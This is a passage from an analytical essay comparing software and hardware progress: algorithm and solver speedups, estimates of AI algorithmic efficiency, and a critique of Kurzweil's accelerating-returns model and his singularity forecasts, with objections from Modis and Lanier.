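|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

At each of these sizes, most algorithm families improved more slowly than hardware. Just under half hardly improved, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. Removing the exponential growth helps more than any improvement in hardware could, because each additional item multiplies the work of an exponential algorithm, so even a much faster chip can handle only a few more items.

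Algorithms improve in jumps, whereas chips improved fairly smoothly. For example, one family of algorithms arranges data into a tree that makes lookups as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced that to about *n*³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about *n* log *n*. Nobody has since found a better growth rate for exact solutions. Grace's and Bixby's curves are smoother because a solver combines many techniques and its makers average its speed over many problems.

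The jumps have also become rarer. During the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, and the rate fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached a mathematical limit, that researchers had already made the easy discoveries, or that they had turned to approximate methods. The explanation matters for a self-improving program, which might make discoveries that are merely difficult but cannot beat an algorithm that is already optimal.

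Counting steps on paper can overstate or understate progress. A family of matrix-multiplication algorithms that began in 1990 looks excellent on paper, but its overheads are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of nobody who had implemented it. They found virtually no growing overheads in the 65 per cent of algorithm families they could check. Their method also ignores any improvement that leaves the growth rate unchanged. If Bixby's example used the same simplex algorithm throughout, its 43,500-fold speed-up would count as no progress.

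### Compilers and careful programming

Few programmers invent algorithms, but nearly all of them use a compiler, so better compilers could speed up software in general. The compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated their contribution with a deliberately simple test, which compares how fast a set of programs runs with the compiler's optimizations on and then off. He assumed that optimization made typical programs about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on it for 36 years. This means compilers doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 per cent a year. The estimate is known as Proebsting's law.

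The estimate is rough, since the fourfold gain is an assumption and a modern compiler with its optimizations off isn't the same as a compiler from the 1960s. But it is consistent with the test by Koch and colleagues on unchanged code, in which the copy of the routine in the 2019 release of CPLEX ran no faster on the modern machine than the copy in the 2000 release. Proebsting concluded that language researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity.

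Rewriting a program to suit the machine can often speed it up far more than a compiler does. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 cores, or separate processors. A short program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, took about seven hours. The same method in C, a language that gives more direct control of the machine, was 47 times as fast. They then spread the work over all the cores, rearranged it so that each core used nearby memory, and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version took less than half a second, more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python program.

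Both versions ran on the same machine with tools from the same period, so none of that speedup is progress over time. It shows how much speed an ordinary program can waste, which was Wirth's complaint. Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to speed up this way, and most programs wouldn't gain nearly as much. Even so, an automated programmer that made such changes with little effort could find large gains without inventing anything, though it could make each gain only once.

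### What happened when processors slowed down

For decades, shrinking transistors made them switch faster without producing more heat per unit of area. That stopped in the mid-2000s. Raising the clock speed (the number of cycles a processor performs each second) would have made chips too hot, so manufacturers put several cores on each chip instead. Sherry and Thompson used processor scores that John Hennessy and David Patterson had assembled. Those scores rose by about 52 per cent a year between 1986 and 2003, but by less than 4 per cent a year by the late 2010s.

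A second core doesn't speed up a program that runs one step at a time. To use the second core, the programmer has to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time, and some work can't be divided this way. Koch and colleagues note that existing programs get no automatic benefit from additional cores.

The solver studies show the same change. In this table, the factors become yearly rates, with 20 years for the later period.

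| Problems | Period | Hardware, per year | Algorithms, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 59% | 66% |
| Linear programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 16% | 12% |
| Mixed-integer programs (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 16% | 22% |

In the last row, algorithms for mixed-integer programs improved faster than hardware, even though their rate of 22 per cent a year is only a third of the rate in the first row. Software can therefore improve faster than hardware simply because hardware has slowed down. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison of the two that doesn't state the period it covers.

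Additional cores also make it harder to separate hardware progress from software progress. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores, but measured hardware speed with a routine that used one. Any gain from the other seven therefore counts as software progress, although it needed both a new chip and a rewritten program. The comparison also leaves out most of the progress in chips designed for parallel work, such as graphics processors. Slow improvement on one core doesn't mean that hardware price-performance has stalled for programs that can use thousands of cores.

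Faster hardware may itself have helped people find better algorithms. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas but can test only those their computers can handle. If so, algorithms that run one step at a time should have improved more slowly once gains in single-core speed slowed. The evidence for this is mixed. Bixby reported little progress in linear programming after 2004, which fits, but he also measured a 43-fold gain in Gurobi's mixed-integer solver between 2009 and 2017.

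### Efficient programs and productive programmers

People wrote all these solvers by hand, and between 1988 and 2004 their linear-programming software improved at least as fast as the chips did. Writing software by hand therefore does not by itself make progress slow. Premise 2 says that software lags because people write it, and as a claim about efficiency this is false for some important problems. Hardware did improve faster than many other algorithms, but some of those had no room left for improvement, no matter who wrote them.

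None of these studies counted labour, so they don't measure programmers' productivity. A solver that doubles in speed every year might need the same ten specialists throughout, or twice as many each year. If it needs twice as many, each programmer achieves less and less even though the program is improving quickly. Testing Brooks's complaint would require dividing the gains by the person-years that went into them.

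Benchmarks like these also need a fixed problem and an answer that a computer can check. A better translation program mostly produces better translations, rather than the same ones faster. The computer scientist Edward Lazowska made this point about the 43,000-fold figure in remarks reproduced in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). He thought software progress was harder to measure on non-numerical tasks, but believed that speech recognition and computer vision had also advanced rapidly.

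Greater efficiency sometimes amounts to a new capability. A factory manager in 1988 could not wait 82 years for a production plan, so for practical purposes the later solvers did something new. But they still needed someone to write the problem in mathematical form first. CPLEX 1.0 could not have worked from a manager's description of the factory in English, however fast it ran.

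## How fast AI software improves compared with chips

Engineers can time a solver on a problem that has one right answer. A language model, which learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write code, has no single endpoint to time. Researchers instead choose a test score and measure how much computation it takes to train a model that reaches it. If methods from 2020 need 100 units of computation and methods from 2022 need 25, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled in two years.

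Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. A developer who uses five times as much computation as before, with methods four times as efficient, has 20 times the effective compute. The resulting model should be as good as one the old methods would have produced with 20 times the computation.

Researchers can rarely compare old and new training methods directly, because hardly anyone trains a large model with outdated methods. Instead, they estimate how scores rise with computation under the old methods, and use that to work out how much computation those methods would have needed to match a newer model's score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same amount of computation to train, but the later model does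 far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rate at which GPT models' scores rise with computation suggests that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. Because the models are about five years apart, this modest uncertainty about the yearly rate compounds into a roughly hundredfold uncertainty about the total gain, which could be anywhere from 32-fold to 3,000-fold.

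### Early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation each of 15 open-source image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, the best such program of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, would give an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

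Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that this result depends on the target. The old methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so the new ones seem to save little. But the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target, which would make nearly all the progress look algorithmic.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 instead of choosing one target. They started from a known relation for a model's loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts the next word:

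*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns), *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more text both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues represented better methods by letting each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and estimated how much more from the data. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two gains multiply. For example, if better methods made each parameter count for twice as much every 24 months and each word count for twice as much every 12 months, efficiency would double every 8 months.

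Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods double effective compute about every 8 months, or a little under threefold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Even a doubling time of 14 months is much faster than Moore's law. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of 22,000 times from better methods, though Ho and colleagues did not observe a saving of even 10,000 times in their data. Physical computation grew about a millionfold in that period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, and more than half of the doublings came from using more computation.

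The formula also treats every developer as equally skilled at any given date, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. At that extreme, software would have a doubling time of six years and improve more slowly than chips.

### Putting many tests on one scale

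Most tests of AI become useless within a few years, because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model one number for capability and each test one for difficulty, and assumed that a model scores about 50 per cent when the two are equal. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

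They then related a model's capability *C* to its training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* was 0.168 on average. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

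The estimate depends almost entirely on *k*. The lower *k* is, the less extra computation helps, and the more of the observed progress must come from better methods. Measuring *k* requires models of different sizes built by the same recipe, and only 12 models qualified, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models give a gain of about 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no improvement. A variant that follows the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable ones, gives 9 times a year.

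### Catching up and pulling ahead

The highest of the well-known figures measures a different quantity, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing model. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

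For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, also Chinese, and scored higher with about a tenth of the training computation. A tenfold reduction every seven and a half months would compound to about 40-fold in a year.

The average of 60 is fragile. The first model to reach an index score of 45 was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less computation. The line for this score therefore shows the computation needed falling almost 30,000-fold a year, although nobody improved the state of the art that much in a week. Excluding this score lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the whole result was due to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which both have a reputation for wasting computation. A rerun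 without them gave an average of 44, and the median stayed at 16. The median is the safer figure. MIRI's own overall expectation for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

Catching up is easier partly because developers can use the leader's model. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the computation to train. This saving is possible only after someone has trained the large model. A feedback loop that is supposed to surpass the best existing system can't do so by copying it, so the slower rate at the frontier matters more to the argument for a singularity.

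The estimates also cover different stages of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then train it further to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure covers only pre-training, while the later figures include some of the gains from further training, which can be large. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Some of the rise from 3 to 6 to 16 times a year therefore comes from a change in what researchers count, so the series does not show that progress is accelerating.

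Reasoning also makes it harder to separate the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. Qwen3-30B-A3B was cheaper to train than the older Qwen model but costs more to run, because it writes much longer answers. A separate 2025 study of running costs by Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition among sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this 3-fold figure with the 2024 training estimate and a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three halving times are close, at 7½, 8 and 6 months respectively, but they don't confirm one another, because making training cheaper is different from making answers cheaper.

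The range of estimates hasn't narrowed much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says software improves by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Ho's best guess in his review is 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and he adds that his guess might change for trivial reasons.

### Chips and training computation

The table gives each of these rates as a doubling time, for comparison with hardware. A quantity that grows *g*-fold a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months.

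| What grows | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Moore's law | 1.4 times | 24 months |
| Hardware price-performance, three decades to 1986 | Brooks | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Computation used to train the largest models | *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 5 times | 5 months |
| Efficiency of image classifiers, 2012–2019 | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 1.7 times | 16 months |
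| Efficiency of pre-training, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Efficiency at the frontier of capability | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 5 months |
| Efficiency in catching up, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

The first two rows don't measure the price-performance of today's AI chips, because Moore's law describes the number of components and Brooks wrote long before anyone designed chips for AI. But software's lead is large enough to hold even if these figures are off by a good deal. To match even the 2024 estimate, AI chips would have to improve more than twice as fast as hardware did in the three decades Brooks described.

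The fivefold annual growth in training computation comes only partly from better chips, because developers have also been buying many more of them. If chips follow Moore's law, they improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the remaining factor of 3.5 has to come from larger purchases, longer training runs and fuller use of each chip.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All the efficiency figures in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues make the most serious objection to that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain but couldn't do so at small scale.

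Their experiments focused on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. They took a small Transformer, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much extra computation it then needed to do equally well. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. Including published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

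Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. If the gap keeps widening at that rate, switching to an early Transformer cut the computation needed at the scale of 2023 by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together with everything else they could account for, the total reduction is 3,360 times, and these two changes make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

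A single improvement that saves more at larger budgets can look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 10 at first, and the saving doubles whenever the budget grows tenfold. A company that keeps raising its budget will measure savings of 10, then 20, then 40 against the old method, without anyone inventing anything further. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for the arrival of further algorithms. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider ever larger models built to one modern design. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but doesn't rise at all against an ordinary Transformer.

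The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The compute budgets of 2023 were more than 100,000 times those of the LSTM runs, and nobody knows how well carefully tuned LSTMs would do at that size. Still, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the two designs by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for more than half of the total.

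More recent models show less of this effect. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the gain from extra computation had grown since 2022–23. All the estimates suggested that it had, but none was statistically significant. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that Transformers gain from scale at nearly the same rate with or without the later improvements. The large scale-dependent improvement came with the Transformer itself, and another may or may not follow. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training computation, so scale can hardly explain that improvement.

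Better data might explain why AI software has improved so fast. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured gain comes from cleaner and better-chosen training text, much of it now written by other models. Patel and Han tested the idea on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by changing the text and the design separately. They compared GPT-2's training text, roughly 9 billion word fragments from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a modern collection that a trained program had filtered for usefulness. The text accounted for most of the gain, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the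 work on design mattered much less.

### Who is ahead

Even if the objection about scale is entirely right, Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation still has efficiency at the frontier growing 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. That is a doubling every 11 months, compared with 24 for Moore's law, and it excludes most of the gains from data and all of those made after pre-training. For someone with a small, fixed budget, chips improve faster than software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at small scale rises perhaps 20-fold over ten years, while Moore's law gives 32-fold.

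AI software is therefore improving faster than chips at the frontier, but part of its lead depends on developers using several times more computation each year. That increase has come mostly from buying more hardware and only partly from better hardware. If the purchases stopped growing, the efficiency gains already made would remain, but the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor would stop widening. Further progress would have to come from new methods or better data. A self-improving program limited to the chips it already has would be in this position from the start.

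Measured by the computation needed for a fixed result, AI software now improves faster than chips, as software did in Grötschel's linear-programming example, so premise 2 is backwards for AI. The oldest complaint, about programmer productivity, remains unanswered because these estimates, like the solver benchmarks, don't count the labour behind the gains.

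## Kurzweil's forecast from long-run trends

Kurzweil got his dates by extrapolating the price of computation, not by measuring software. He argued separately that the software would be ready soon after the hardware. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out the trend and a mathematical model of it four years before *The Singularity Is Near*.

### A law made of S-curves

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next, so that progress is exponential or faster. One of his examples is the use of computers to design better computers. He adds a second feedback, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

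Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially forever. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then rapidly, and levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. Growth continues because they switch to another method. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by magnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. He expected it to end by 2019 and thought circuits built in three dimensions would take over.

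Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of the instructions per second that $1,000 in constant dollars bought on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially.

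Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress as a whole. He claims that its pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. That total counts each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, while a smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters, because progress as a whole, unlike calculations per second per dollar, has no unit that anyone could use to check either figure.

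### The model and its algebra

Kurzweil's model begins with two quantities. *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a fixed cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V*

Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *C*₁*C*₂ is 0.35 a year, for example, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

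That makes a straight line on the logarithmic graph, whereas Kurzweil's points bend upwards. To explain the bend, he adds a third quantity, *N*, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computation that people buy, so the second equation becomes:

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*NV*

Kurzweil makes a mistake in solving this. His printed answer has the form *V* = *a*(*b*^(*ct*))^(*dt*), which he calls a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals *a* times *b*^(*cdt*²). Because the exponent grows with the square of time, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it would rise by the same percentage.

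The equation does have a double-exponential solution. If spending is *N* = e^(*gt*), and *k* stands for *C*₁*C*₂, then d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*gt*)*W*, and

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. This has an exponential inside an exponential, as Kurzweil wanted. His conclusion follows from his assumptions even though his algebra doesn't get there.

The corrected solution raises a worse problem, however. It makes the growth rate of computing power equal to *kN*, so the growth rate should double whenever spending doubles. In the curve Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, the growth rate rises only 3.4-fold in a century. Spending on computation must have risen far more than that between the census machines of 1900 and the year 2000. By 2005 Kurzweil put it at over 100 billion dollars a year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a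 summary of his argument. Extra spending therefore can't have sped up progress nearly as much as the model requires. Another problem is that knowledge in the model comes from computation alone, although people did most of the design work throughout the period the graph covers.

### The curve and the chips

Kurzweil's forecasts don't depend on the faulty formula, because the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential:

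calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table gives its value in five different years, and how long price-performance takes to double at that point on the curve.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
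| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Kurzweil compared these numbers with the human brain. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computation around 2023, and the curve gives about 10¹⁶ for that year.

Chips have not kept up with the curve. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips customers were buying by the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for $1,000. The curve is nearly 80 times higher. The gap may be larger, since a bit-operation is probably a smaller unit than one of Kurzweil's calculations. If a calculation on eight-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations, the gap is a factor of about 600. Inflation since 2001 would explain less than a factor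 of two.

Kurzweil has a defence, though probably a weak one. His figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations that a neural network performs, and he expected special hardware to do these at least 100 times as cheaply as ordinary calculations. The curve therefore implies only about 10¹⁵ ordinary calculations per second for 2026, which is close to what the chips deliver. But today's AI chips are already special hardware for neural networks and get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, so their figures probably include most of Kurzweil's allowance.

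Without the allowance, the chips of late 2025 reach the level the curve predicted for between 2017 and 2020, which makes them six to nine years late. That is a respectable result for a forecast made in 2001 about a quantity that had risen by fourteen powers of ten in a century. In *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a defender of Kurzweil extended the graph to 2023 and found the trend essentially unbroken, while other analysts reported doubling times of two or three years. These findings can coexist because a hundredfold shortfall is easy to overlook on a graph that spans more than twenty powers of ten.

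Hardware is falling further behind Kurzweil's forecast, though. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, whereas Kurzweil's curve has it doubling every 11 months. Price-performance is still improving exponentially, but on this evidence its growth rate isn't increasing as he predicted.

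### Modis on choosing a curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts from growth curves, thought Kurzweil had picked the wrong kind of curve. He also objected in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) that Kurzweil judged his fits by R², a measure of correlation. Points on a steep line can correlate perfectly with points on a nearly flat one, so a high R² does not show that a curve fits.

Modis also knew the weaknesses of some of Kurzweil's data because he had collected it himself. Kurzweil's book opens with graphs of milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, which become more frequent towards the present. They came from two of Modis's articles. One of Modis's lists of milestones consisted of his own guesses, and another came from a biology professor's class assignment. Kurzweil took Modis's fourteen lists, added a list that was the average of thirteen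 of them, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

The writer and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied on the website Edge that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier thought any calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than the machines of 2001. For computers this is a good answer, at least about the direction of the trend, but it doesn't help with the milestones, because somebody has to decide what counts as one. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) reported that an acquaintance had told him Facebook belonged on the list, and wondered whether milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better.

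His main argument is that natural growth follows a logistic curve, the standard mathematical S-curve:

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date at which *X* reaches half of *M*, and α sets the steepness. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential *M*e^(α(*t* − *t*₀)). Even when *X* has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11 per cent higher. An exponential will therefore fit very well if only the early data are available.

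Modis then tried to estimate the ceilings. Kurzweil had written that many trends were near the "knee" of their curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis looked at oil production, world population and Moore's law, and found that a plausible knee came at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. By that estimate, a trend at its knee can grow by at most another factor of 14. But Modis also says, correctly, that an exponential has no knee because it looks the same at every scale, so he can't use the knee to measure how much growth remains.

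Early data also cannot determine the ceiling. Before the curve bends, *M* and *t*₀ affect it only through the combination *M*e^(−α*t*₀), so a ceiling a thousand times higher with a suitably later midpoint would fit the same data. Kurzweil agreed that computation has limits but placed them centuries away. He could have fitted his data with an S-curve too.

Modis's own forecasts have done badly. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold after 2012. The latest Intel processor on his graph had about 3 billion, while Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell chip has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon. He thought internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent of the population for the time being, but well over half of the world is now online. He also doubted that anyone would want the computing power Kurzweil forecast, arguing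 that drivers, similarly, no longer ask for faster cars. But AI developers have since increased the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year.

His argument about the milestones was stronger. He calculated that if they had continued to follow an exponential trend, a new one on the scale of the transistor or the internet would have arrived every six days by 2022.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

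In *ONE HALF OF AN ARGUMENT*, his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) expected $1,000 worth of hardware to match the brain by about 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come perhaps in 2040 or 2050. The 2005 book was more precise, predicting that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation, and that the singularity would come in 2045.

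AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation behind the second date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computation, enough to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil thought this equalled all living human brains together, but he did not consider it a deep enough change to call a singularity. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the computing capacity made each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

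AI Impacts questions Kurzweil's threshold of a billion. If machines match the whole of humanity in the early 2030s, something disruptive might well happen then, so 2045 looks more like a latest date than a best guess. The calculation also leaves out software. It estimates how much arithmetic machines could do and assumes that there will be programs that can use it intelligently.

The 2045 date also depends heavily on the double exponential. A billionfold rise in price-performance takes 30 doublings, which would have to come about every five months to fit between the early 2030s and 2045. If price-performance doubled every year, the rise would take 30 years and end in the early 2060s. At the 21-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured, it would take more than 50 years.

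Kurzweil has kept both dates. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he said that he was "sticking with" 2045 and that machines would probably reach the human level before 2029. But he now described the price-performance of computation as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion. A straight line means a constant doubling time, so Kurzweil has in effect given up the acceleration that led to 2045. The two figures imply a doubling time of about a year and a half. At that pace, the 30 doublings after the early 2030s would take 45 years and last until the late 2070s.

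Kurzweil's estimate of the computation a mind needs has changed greatly. He told Science Friday that human performance takes about a trillion calculations per second, a twenty-thousandth of his 2001 figure for the brain. By his own price figure, the hardware would have cost about seven dollars in 2024. He was speaking off the cuff, and he got at least one other number wrong, giving the total growth since 1939 as 75-quadrillionfold when his figures make it about 19-quadrillionfold. Still, if anything like a trillion is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle to human-level AI some time before 2024.

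Kurzweil's expectations for 2045 have also changed, or at least he now stresses a different part of them. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can hardly see. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI, using brain–computer interfaces that add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. Such an interface depends on surgery, medical trials and people's willingness to have one, and trends in chip prices are little help in predicting these.

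### Lanier on brittle software

Kurzweil accepted from the start that enough hardware would not by itself produce intelligence. Lanier thought he had badly underestimated how much else was needed. In *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, a 2000 essay for Edge, Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law" in software, which grew slower and more bloated as processors improved. Wirth had made the same complaint, but Lanier also attributed the slowdown to growth in the problems that software had to solve. His old laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was faster in every respect but had to run overnight, because it had far more files to index and the work grew faster than the number of files.

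Lanier also complained that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, so a small mistake can stop a large program, and the old code inside every big system makes such mistakes more likely. He joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from the superintelligent robots. Another of his points bears directly on premise 3, the claim that a machine programmer would remove the limit on software. Programmers under time pressure take shortcuts that make the program harder for whoever changes it next. Lanier thought machines writing code might do the same, since they would face the same pressure.

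Kurzweil told Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that users could have had instant responses if they had been willing to do without new features. He also noted that in 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, could recognize continuous speech and needed five minutes of training.

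Kurzweil conceded, though, that programmer productivity lagged behind hardware. He estimated that it doubled about every six years, while hardware doubled every year. His evidence was his experience at his own companies, where three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. That is a gain of roughly 12 to 20 times, which fits a doubling time of about six years. Hardware that doubled annually would have improved 33-million-fold over the same 25 years.

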